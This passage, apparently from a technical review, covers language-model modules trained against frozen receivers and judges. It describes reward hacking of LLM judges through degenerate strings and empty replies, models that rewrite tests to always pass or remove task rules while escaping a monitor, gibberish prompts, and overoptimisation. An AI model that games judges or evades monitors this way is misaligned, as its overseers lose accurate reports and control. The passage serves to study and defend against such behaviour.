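| Taxes | GPT-4.1 mini | +12.0 | GPT-5.2 | +18.4 |
| Translation | GPT-4o mini | +12.7 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | +4.9 |
| Translation | GPT-4o mini | +12.7 | GPT-5 | +1.6 |
| Puzzles | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 | gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| Puzzles | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 | GPT-5 nano | +1.2 |
| Puzzles | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
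| Puzzles | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 | GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| Puzzles | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 | Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

The prompts clearly helped a larger model of the same family, but on average they did little or nothing for the other receivers. Singhal and colleagues say that their prompt-writer improves models from entirely different families, which is a generous reading of these averages. Their claim rests on the best of ten prompts for each receiver, which gained 8.5 points for GPT-5 nano and 2.8 for Gemma. Choosing the best of ten by their test scores favours lucky prompts, and someone using the system has to choose before seeing those scores.

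Their test also differs from that of Asawa and colleagues because the prompt-writer saw ten attempts by each new receiver before writing. The researchers were therefore testing whether its skill at diagnosing a model carries over, not whether an old message still works. The skill carried over modestly to a new subject. On a test of deductive logic with gpt-oss-20b, accuracy was 53.0% to 54.4% using the trained models' prompts and 50.0% using the untrained model's. It was 59.6% using GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts and 65.5% using prompts found by an automatic search.

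### What kept the advice in English

Rewarding these advisors for correct answers can't fully explain their success, because Wang and colleagues also scored their speaker against the correct picture, and it still drifted.

The starting point probably matters more. The speaker in the reference game had to learn from scratch which tokens to use, whereas the advisors began as language models that already wrote good English. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen messages that a module sometimes writes, and a language model very rarely writes gibberish. The speaker also learned from gradients passed back through the listener, while the advisors had to learn by trial and error from the receiver's answers.

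The tasks also differ in how much a message has to convey. Picking one of three pictures takes at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, so any three signals the listener can tell apart are enough. A meaningless signal is much less likely to make a model calculate someone's taxes correctly. These explanations are compatible, and because the projects differ in all these respects at once, comparing them doesn't show which matters most.

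### Unreadable messages that transfer

Many unreadable messages, unlike the speaker's, still work with a new receiver. In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for frozen language models. On seven text-classification tasks, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people. Some contained recognisable hints, such as "Absolutely" for judging the sentiment of a review. Others were gibberish, such as "imentariesariesaryary", which reached about 80% accuracy at sorting news articles by topic.

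Many of these prompts also worked on other models, including models of a different type. Deng and colleagues suggest that language models share structures that such prompts activate. A reviewer who only checked whether the prompts helped a second model would have approved them.

An ordinary instruction could work about as well as gibberish, though. In another experiment, the frozen model had to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment, and one of the learned prompts was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The learned prompts averaged 61.4 on a combined measure of preserved content, correct sentiment and grammar, while three prompts written by people scored 62.3, 50.5 and 47.4. Training found gibberish because it searched for any five tokens that worked.

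Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable equivalents of ordinary prompts. They took a readable prompt, collected 100 responses to it from Vicuna, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and looked for another prompt $p$ that made those responses $d_1,\dots,d_{100}$ as probable as possible:

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{100}\ln P(d_i\mid p).$$

They started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt and repeatedly swapped single tokens, using the model's gradients to choose promising replacements. For "Describe the star formation process", they arrived at "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". They then measured the KL divergence between the model's responses to each prompt and its responses to the original, which is a different comparison from that between a trained module and its starting point. The divergence was 4.4 for the gibberish and 16.3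 for GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", so the gibberish reproduced the effect of the original prompt more closely.

The researchers tried 100 of these twins on other models and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original prompt. On Vicuna, 71 received the top mark, compared with 75 on Google's Gemini Pro, which had played no part in the search. Claude 3 Haiku had the fewest, with 36. Replacing a single token generally changed the responses more in a twin than in an ordinary prompt, which suggests that the strange tokens matter as well as recognisable fragments such as "of stars".

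These are old models, and newer ones may react differently to garbled text. Still, a prompt can transfer to another model without being readable. Deng and colleagues found that prompts transferred well from small models to large ones but lost much of their effect in the other direction, while Melamed and colleagues found the reverse. A reviewer choosing a second model therefore can't assume that the strongest one available provides the hardest test.

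### Readable messages that don't mean what they say

A message can also be readable and still mislead the reader about why it works. One example is a continuous prompt, a list of vectors that a model takes in place of words. People sometimes interpret such a prompt by replacing each vector with the word closest to it. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained continuous prompts whose closest words spelled out a text the researchers had chosen, but which still performed within about 2% of the best prompts they could find for the task. The text could even describe a different or contradictory task, so reading it did not reveal what the model was acting on.

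When a prompt is ordinary text, the receiver processes the same words a human would read, but those words may affect it for reasons other than their meaning. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a prompt's instructions with irrelevant text often did not lower performance.

An experiment by Asawa and colleagues gives a mild example. They assigned each imaginary user a preferred review length, which the advisor had to discover from its rewards. For a user called Alex, who wanted 1,000 words, the trained advisor correctly asked for that length, but it also wrote that Alex enjoyed detailed analysis and should get a discussion of plot, characters and themes. The reward depended only on word count, so training never tested these invented claims, and they would mislead anyone who read the advice to learn about Alex.

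One prompt from Singhal and colleagues tells the receiver to work through every step and verify the result, and forbids expressions of doubt such as "probably" and "I think". This may well keep a model from giving up too soon on hard problems. But a program checks only the final answer, so the reward would still favour the prompt if it also led the receiver to hide justified doubt. The reward doesn't measure this effect on honesty, even though the instruction is clear to a human reader.

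A reviewer can test whether the advice's meaning matters by changing its wording and its content separately. If another model rephrases the advice and the receiver's results stay as good, the exact wording wasn't essential. If the receiver does just as well with advice meant for a different taxpayer, the specific content wasn't helping. The reviewer should compare how many answers are correct, not whether the responses match, because even a fair paraphrase can change the responses a lot, as it did with the question about stars.

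### Limiting the messages

Designers can discourage drift by restricting what the module may send, most bluntly by giving it a small vocabulary. In the reference game, this raised accuracy with a held-out listener from 36% to 80% on new games. But the speaker still did better with its training listener, which reached 90% on the same games. Fifteen tokens allow about 577 billion different ten-token messages, so the speaker could still send odd ones.

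A looser restriction may achieve very little. Melamed and colleagues limited their search to tokens that appeared in a collection of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 available. The resulting prompts had fewer strange characters but imitated the originals about as well as before.

Limits on format are easy to impose, but they only stop broken output from reaching the receiver. Singhal and colleagues require the prompt-writer to put its prompt between fixed markers and to show where the question belongs, and they give it a reward of −0.1 if it doesn't. These rules don't restrict the meaning of a well-formed prompt.

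A fluency penalty lowers the score of text that a language model finds improbable. Melamed and colleagues added one to their search, which in effect then maximised

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(d_i\mid p)+\gamma\ln P(p),$$

where $P(p)$ is the probability of the prompt itself and $\gamma$ sets how much fluency counts. The prompts became more natural, but they imitated the originals less closely. In direct comparisons, the version without the penalty won about 70% of the time.

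The drop in performance was greater for Deng and colleagues, who limited their network's choice of each token to the 20 most likely under GPT-2. This lowered the prompts' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, from 254,000 to 82, but it also lowered the score for preserving a review's content from 72.1 to 52.4.

Readable prompts can still work well. The best human-written prompt also scored 72.1 for content, though it was a full instruction, much longer than five tokens. The fluency constraint hurt performance because the network's prompts also had to be very short, and one of its fluent prompts was just "I love my life (". A designer who wants readable messages should therefore let the module write longer ones. Singhal and colleagues did this, and their model produced the readable prompt about showing no doubt without a fluency or KL penalty.

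Deng and colleagues warn that if the reward is the probability of the correct label, training can find prompts that make the model almost certain of a single label regardless of the input text. They instead rewarded the difference in probability between the correct label and the most probable incorrect one, and gave extra weight to cases where the correct label was the most probable. In their tests, training with this reward found good prompts more consistently.

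When a program can't check the outcome, designers often use a model as a judge, and the module can then exploit the judge as well as the receiver. Asawa and colleagues rewarded reviews for the right length by counting words, but used GPT-5 mini to judge whether they had the right reading level. Their advisor scored 99.6% on the reading-level task. Testing it with a new receiver can't confirm that score if the same judge marks the new reviews.

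### Testing with a held-out receiver

The held-out receiver test is worth running despite the evil twins, because it can reveal a failure that new test questions miss. The speaker in the reference game would have looked excellent if it had been tested only with its training listener. The test requires measuring the receiver on inputs not used in training, under three conditions: with no messages, with messages from the untrained module and with messages from the trained one. In the tax experiment, the untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 12.8 points, so comparing only the two advisors would have made training's benefit to the pipeline look twice as large as it was.

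A large loss of performance with a new receiver is a warning sign of a private code, but not proof. GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points from the translation advisor, probably because it had little left to gain. It scored 46.2 without help, and a human expert scored 51.6. A receiver can also be too weak to follow good advice. The loss is stronger evidence of a private code if the new receiver has room to improve and does well with plain instructions written by a person.

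The loss can also be partial. On the task with preferred review lengths, the advisor achieved a reward of 0.94 out of 1 with GPT-4o mini, the model it was trained with. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it raised the reward from 0.433 to 0.836. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that the advice is "especially tailored" to the model in training, but most of it was useful to Claude too. Such tailoring may suit someone who will use only one receiver, though a new version of that receiver could require retraining the advisor.

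The results with the logic puzzles show that receivers from several families make a better test than a larger model from the same family, since quirks can transfer between models. To check whether the messages are readable, a reviewer has to read them or ask other people to act on them.

### When the advisor passes on the answer

Some messages would pass all of these tests even though the module isn't advising the receiver. Suppose the tax advisor calculates the correct figure itself and tells the larger model to report it. The message is readable and has no hidden meaning, and any competent receiver can use it. The proxy score rises because the figure is correct.

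This isn't exploitation, because the gain doesn't depend on any error by the receiver. Copying a correct figure is a sensible response to receiving one. It would be exploitation if the module sent a wrong figure that only a faulty checker would accept.

Passing on the answer can still defeat the purpose of the system. The tutor that gave away solutions failed because its designers wanted the student to learn. The tax pipeline uses a larger model because it should be better at the calculation than the small advisor. If the larger model only copies the advisor's answer, the pipeline can be no more accurate than the advisor. Its behavior also becomes hard to predict on problems the advisor can't solve, especially if the receiver defers to a confident wrong answer.

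The boundary between advising the receiver and giving it the answer isn't always sharp. For a user who wanted ten-word reviews, the trained advisor of Asawa and colleagues recommended a brief, no-nonsense review and gave an example: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." The receiver could infer the right length from the example or copy it. Either would count as success, since the task was to write a review that the user would like.

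A designer can measure the difference by having the advisor answer the questions alone, counting how often its messages contain the final answer, and removing those answers to see how much of the benefit remains. Suppose the pipeline is right 77% of the time. The receiver adds little if the advisor alone is right 75% of the time, but it must contribute much of the accuracy if the advisor alone is right only 30% of the time. To see whether the advice helps the receiver, the designer can compare that 77% with the receiver's accuracy alone.

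## Finding a frozen scorer's flaws before and during training

A frozen judge needs to be tested separately, because trying a held-out receiver doesn't test the judge. Suppose the checker in the tax pipeline is a frozen language model that compares the final figure with the correct one and replies yes or no. Developers usually test such a judge by measuring how often it agrees with a reliable grader on ordinary answers. But training can move the module towards answers that such a test wouldn't include.

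In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose an audit that examines the judge and the starting module together and use it to predict which flaw the module will exploit first.

### Measuring exposure

The auditor begins by listing degenerate outputs, which contain no real attempt at the task. For the tax judge, these could include a lone punctuation mark, a bare claim that the figure is correct, or an instruction to accept the answer. The auditor then measures the judge's false-positive rate on each output by submitting it as the answer to several hundred questions. Lyu and colleagues used 471 mathematics problems. They tested exact strings because a judge's rate on one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for that type of output.

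The next step is to sample the starting module on the questions it will train on, and count how often it produces each pattern. This frequency multiplied by the false-positive rate is the pattern's *exposure*. It is easier to interpret after multiplying by $N$, the number of responses in a training step:

$$E=N\times\hat p\times\mathrm{FPR},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured frequency. $E$ is the number of responses per step that the judge should wrongly reward for this pattern at the start of training. The exposures below are all in this form.

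In one of the experiments, each training step had 256 responses. The starting module claimed in 2.16% of its responses that an advanced method had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted 61% of such claims. In another 0.39%, the module claimed that theorems would prove the answer but gave no working, and the judge accepted 90% of those. The exposures are

$$256\times0.0216\times0.61\approx3.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad256\times0.0039\times0.90\approx0.9.$$

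The module exploited the claims about an advanced method first, as their exposure would suggest. An auditor who looked only at the judge would worry most about the claims about theorems.

The researchers took 4,000 samples from each starting module for each set of questions. If a pattern never appears in that many responses, its exposure is probably below 0.19, even if the judge always accepts it. That was low enough for 300-step training runs, in which exploitation took hold only after the judge had rewarded a pattern a few hundred times. In a 3,000-step run, an exposure of 0.19 could produce more than 500 rewards, so a longer run needs a larger sample.

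### Testing the prediction

The researchers first had to make exploitation likely enough to study. Their module, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, produced one of their 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. So they took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced some with degenerate outputs, and fine-tuned it on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three starting modules so that every pattern appeared at every rate.

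They then ran GRPO with a judge as the only source of reward and no KL penalty. The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs without planted patterns. The module exploited the judge in 12 runs, none of them controls.

| What the auditor ranks patterns by | Runs in which the first exploited pattern ranked top | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
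| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. These values come from the 24 runs with the four judges used to develop the method. On the other three judges, exposure performed just as well, with an AUROC of 0.995 against 0.979 for the false-positive rate.

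The false-positive rate has a high AUROC because it rules out the many patterns that a judge nearly always rejects. Exposure is more useful for choosing among the remaining flaws. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than chance at predicting whether the module would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of the module's ordinary answers, but the module exploited it on hard questions from all three starting points. The model that judge was fine-tuned from was right on 93.3%, and the module exploited it from only one starting point. The more accurate judge accepted one degenerate string on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate judge. A test on ordinary answers misses this flaw because it contains no such strings.

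The 12 runs started from only three modules, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs would be. Six further runs provide a better test, because each had its own starting module. Each also had two planted patterns that made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose the pairs of patterns so that exposure would give a different prediction from the false-positive rate in four runs and from frequency in the other two. They recorded the predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

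It also gave a rough idea of timing. In the main runs, exploitation took hold at about step $281/E^{1.03}$, so doubling a pattern's exposure $E$ roughly halved the time. For the claims about an advanced method, the prediction was step 81, with a 90% range from 43 to 151, and exploitation took hold at step 50. In all six runs, exploitation took hold within the predicted range but earlier than the central prediction. Anyone scheduling checks on a training run should therefore allow for exploitation starting earlier than predicted.

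The main weakness is that the researchers planted the patterns. The experiments therefore show that exposure works when a module already produces degenerate outputs fairly often, but not how a module comes to produce them. They also covered only one small module and integer-answer mathematics, and tested only patterns that researchers already knew about, whereas an auditor can't calculate the exposure of an exploit that nobody has thought of.

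### Why the module exploited the judge only on hard questions

The researchers classed a question as hard if the original module got one or two of eight attempts right, and as easy if it got five to seven right. With planted patterns, the module exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard questions but in none of the 12 runs on easy questions, although some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4.

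The explanation lies in how GRPO compares each response with its group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses to hard questions and 64% of responses to easy ones. The advantage is therefore about 1.8 on a hard question and 0.7 on an easy one, so each successful exploit counts about 2.6 times as much on the hard question. These advantages are slightly smaller than the formula given earlier would produce, because the researchers use the sample standard deviation.

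A pattern also loses ground whenever the judge rejects it. Averaged over successes and failures, its advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this is about +0.98 on hard questions and −0.06 on easy ones. An honest attempt at an easy question does slightly better than the exploit, so training should not favour the exploit there. Multiplying this quantity by each pattern's frequency raised AUROC to 0.993, mostly because the new score correctly ranked patterns on easy questions low.

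Using an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would narrow the gap between hard and easy questions but not remove it. The hard and easy questions also came from different mixes of sources, which could explain part of the result. Still, an auditor should measure exposure on the hardest questions in the training set. Developers can't simply drop those questions, since they are often the ones the module most needs to learn from.

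### Which flaws to patch

In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern the judge had accepted most often in an audit. The module had previously exploited a different pattern, and it exploited that one again. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern that the module had exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and then the module exploited a different pattern.

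Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the starting module's responses 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage. Auditors should compare these two rates before they trust the ranking.

It is safer to keep patching until no pattern has a high exposure. On hard questions, the module exploited the judge in 12 of the 13 main runs whose highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the 8 below that. This threshold applies only to 300-step runs and would probably be lower for longer ones.

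Patching by exposure can still leave a flaw that becomes important later. In the worked example, the claims about theorems had an exposure of only 0.9, but they began to spread at step 70 and had displaced the first exploit by step 300. Once most outputs in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's 61% acceptance rate. The claims about theorems, which are accepted 90% of the time, then score above average. Later exploits appeared in six runs in total, and each had a higher false-positive rate than the one it followed. Exposure doesn't predict these later exploits because it is calculated from the starting module. A pattern with a very high false-positive rate is therefore worth patching even if the module rarely produces it.

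The number of questions on which an exploit works also matters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication questions. The model had only 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of each one exactly. Their scorer always accepted one wrong answer per question, and they varied how many questions shared the same one.

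Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer. When all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, and with three times the learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. This happens because the questions share the model's weights, so when the scorer accepts or rejects an answer on one question, that answer becomes more or less likely on the others. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model.

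They also compared two repairs that removed equally many scoring errors. Removing the shared wrong answer led to a true accuracy of 98.7%, while removing the scattered wrong answers led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The scorer's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no problem.

This supports auditing a judge by submitting the same string as the answer to hundreds of questions, since that finds strings the judge wrongly accepts on almost any question. The results come from a toy task, and nobody has yet shown the effect in a full-sized language model. Whether training strengthened or weakened a wrong answer also depended on the learning rate. At high rates, training strengthened even wrong answers that worked on only one question.

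### A collapse that nobody planted

Exploitation can also arise without planted examples. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 questions, and the frozen Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with reference answers. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged, even though the reward included a small KL penalty.

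The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. It replied to 94% of them with the same two-word heading and then stopped. The judge marked about 90% of these empty replies as correct. Real solutions often begin with such a heading, so stopping early may have been enough for the model to discover the exploit. The researchers didn't measure how often it did this before training, so it's unknown whether that rate would have predicted the collapse.

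They then tested ten short, empty replies on several judges and five sets of questions. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the large judge. Yet on ordinary answers, the large judge agreed with human markers better than the smaller one did. This is further evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it will behave as a reward.

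Those models are now old, but developers can't assume that a newer judge is safe without testing it. Lyu and colleagues audited two Qwen judges released in 2026. One accepted any given string on at most 1.5% of problems, while the other accepted a single symbol on 84.7%.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the reference, instead of looking at the reply. Consistent with this, removing the question from the judge's prompt lowered the large judge's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably lower the rate, and it raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average from 12.6% to 40.4%.

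The researchers' main fix was to retrain the judge. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 existing examples of marked answers and fine-tuned two models on the combined set. The new 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty replies 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% at worst, although none of the ten had appeared in its training data. It also agreed with human markers about as well as GPT-4o did.

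The added examples account for only part of the improvement. The same starting model, fine-tuned on just the 160,000 existing examples, accepted empty replies only 1.1% of the time on average. But its worst rate was 11.5%, and a module in training can exploit a single weakness. The added examples helped most by reducing that worst-case rate.

The researchers tested the repaired judges with fixed strings but did not report training a module against them. Reinforcement learning might find a different flaw, so an auditor needs to measure a judge's exposure to exploits again after a repair. Some developers also retrain the scorer repeatedly. To find more strings to test, the researchers searched 1.5 million sentences and words for ones similar to known exploits. GPT-4o accepted two rewordings found this way on 43% and 50% of school arithmetic questions. The researchers also suggest studying phrases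 at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work.

### Watching for exploitation during training

An audit can miss an exploit, so developers also need to monitor training with a hidden checker, which measures the true outcome but never contributes to the reward. Every 10 steps, Lyu and colleagues had their module answer 100 reserved questions twice, and a program compared each final answer with the reference answer. They measured the share of outputs that matched a known pattern, passed the judge and failed the checker. They considered exploitation to have begun if this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive checks.

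They could count outputs by pattern because they knew what they had planted. A developer looking for unknown exploits has to count every output that the judge accepts and the checker rejects. It might seem enough to compare the average proxy score with the average mark from the checker. But if $S$ is the judge's mark and $C$ the checker's, both either 0 or 1, the gap is

$$\overline S-\overline C=P(S=1,C=0)-P(S=0,C=1).$$

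A judge that wrongly accepts 8% of outputs and wrongly rejects another 8% has a gap of zero because the errors cancel out. The developer should therefore track wrong acceptances separately and compare their rate with the rate before training, since a judge makes some mistakes even on honest work.

The right threshold depends on how often the judge wrongly accepts an output. With 200 independent outputs per check and a steady 2% rate of wrong acceptances, a rise of 5 points between two checks would almost never happen by chance. At a steady 20%, it would happen about one time in ten, so the developer needs more outputs per check or a higher threshold. It is best to set the threshold before training, because developers are tempted to explain away a warning when the score is rising.

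Lyu and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate, but they counted how often the 24 runs with their four main judges would have crossed other thresholds. Their rule registered 9 cases of exploitation. Halving the threshold and requiring only one check gave 12. Doubling the threshold still gave 9, so their clearest cases did not depend on the exact rule.

Checks need to be frequent because exploitation can spread quickly. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole. The proxy score levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true score peaked at about 0.5, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and reached zero after two. A developer who ran the checker every 100 steps would have discovered the exploitation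 only after it was widespread.

The same researchers looked for a sign of exploitation that doesn't require a checker. They subtracted a model's starting weights from its current ones and used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple parts, to find the dominant direction of change. They then measured how similar this direction was at steps 20 and 80, with 1 meaning no change. The similarity averaged around 0.8 in a run without exploitation and about 0.2 lower in a run with it. In some layers of the exploiting model, it fell below 0.1.

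Developers can't yet use this as an alarm, because the researchers set no threshold and reported no false-alarm rate, and a model might also change direction when it learns a useful new skill. Timing is another problem, because the proxy score had levelled off long before step 80. The evidence is better for a related remedy, which restricts training to directions learned from a short period of supervised training on clean examples. With five such directions allowed, the true score was still 0.529 after two passes through the data. But the method requires clean examples, and allowing too few directions can limit what the model learns.

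When no program can check the answer, as with the soundness of tax advice, people have to act as the hidden checker. They can't mark 200 outputs every 10 steps for long, so signs that take less effort to monitor can help decide when people should check. A sudden drop in response length would have exposed the collapse that Zhao and colleagues described, but monitoring length would not expose an exploit that looks like a normal answer.

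### Routing exploits into a removable part

Penalising the exploits that a monitor flags can teach the module to exploit the reward in ways the monitor doesn't catch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem with an 8-billion-parameter model and proposes an alternative to penalties.

The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target. It returned both a solution and the program that tested it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number must be used once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the always-passing tests. When the researchers penalised the responses it flagged, those tests disappeared, but the model removed the rule about numbers in about 26%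 of its responses.

A developer who relied on this monitor would have been satisfied with a model that often cheated. The researchers ranked the baseline models by a score such a developer could see, which combined a high proxy score with a low rate of detected cheating. The top-ranked model cheated in 28% of its responses.

The alternative adds two small sets of new weights, called adapters, to a frozen base model. Responses that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters. Flagged responses update only one, at double strength, and the developer removes that adapter after training. Flagging a response doesn't change its reward, so switching to a kind of cheating that the monitor misses earns the model no extra reward. The researchers also trained the other adapter alone on a separate coding task without loopholes, so that the model would still work after the removal.

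With both adapters in place, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its responses. After the researchers removed the adapter, it cheated in only 1.6%, down from 4.7% before this training. Its solve rate also rose by over 15 percentage points from the start, measured on a version of the task where cheating was impossible. One likely reason is that the model had already learned a way to cheat that earned reward and that the monitor could detect, so training gave it little incentive to find others.

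In six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, the researchers limited the monitor to flagging 10% of the cheating it could recognise. Removing the adapter still often lowered cheating substantially, but the model often learned the intended task less well than with a penalty.

Removal can also fail. In one of those tasks, an addition exercise, the researchers swapped the kinds of cheating that the monitor could and couldn't detect, and the model still cheated about 60% of the time after the removal. In a version of a sorting task, cheating earned so much reward that the model produced almost no honest answers to learn from. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest answers more worthwhile.

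The researchers used simple rules as monitors in these reinforcement learning experiments. They did not test language-model judges or report the effect of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags an honest solution, what the model learns from that solution goes only into the adapter that the developer will remove. Occasional false alarms might do little harm, but a monitor that regularly flags a correct, unusual method could prevent the final model from learning it.

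## Setting how far to optimise against a frozen scorer

An audit can remove a frozen scorer's worst flaws, but some will remain, so developers also have to decide how far to optimise against it. If they stop too early, they miss improvements the scorer could still have guided, and if they continue too long, they overoptimise. Measuring the true outcome throughout training would show them when to stop, but for many tasks that means paying people to judge thousands of outputs.

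### A model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labelled pairs. They froze the proxies and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each one, using either best-of-$n$ selection or reinforcement learning. At this stage they used the gold model only to measure the results.

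One of their questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Of 10 answers, the one with the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

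### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues compared the average gold score with $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ governs the early improvement, and $\beta$ the damage that builds up with distance. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

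For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. The slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$. The peak is therefore at a KL of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 answers, and the gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta=1$.

For reinforcement learning, suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$. The slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\ln d$, which reaches zero at

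$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}=e^{1.5}\approx4.5.$$

That is a KL of about 20 nats, and the gold score there is $\beta d$, or about 1.8.

| Where optimisation stops | Best-of-$n$: KL | Best-of-$n$: gold score | Reinforcement learning: KL | Reinforcement learning: gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At half the peak's KL | 2 nats ($n\approx19$) | 0.91 | 10 nats | 1.71 |
| At the peak | 4 nats ($n\approx147$) | 1.00 | 20 nats | 1.79 |
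| At twice the peak's KL | 8 nats ($n\approx8{,}100$) | 0.83 | 40 nats | 1.66 |

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak, and stopping at half the peak's KL loses less of the improvement than going to twice it. Stopping early also saves a lot of computation. With best-of-$n$, sampling 19 answers gives 91% of the improvement that sampling 147 does.

The constants in these examples are illustrative, but reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-$n$ in the experiments, and it reached a higher gold score. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the starting model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Developers therefore can't use a KL budget set for one method with the other.

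Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in the true score with different kinds of scorer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it in best-of-$n$ selection on school mathematics problems with known answers, so it can happen even when the true score doesn't come from a model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it in reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. In one medical experiment, the true score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A developer who always trained for 600 steps would have lost much more of the true score on one task than on the other.

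### What moves the peak

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so training could go further against a larger proxy before reaching the peak. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size. With $\alpha$ fixed, small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect. In the example above, raising $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.5 would move the peak from 20 nats to 7.4 and lower its score from 1.8 to 1.4.

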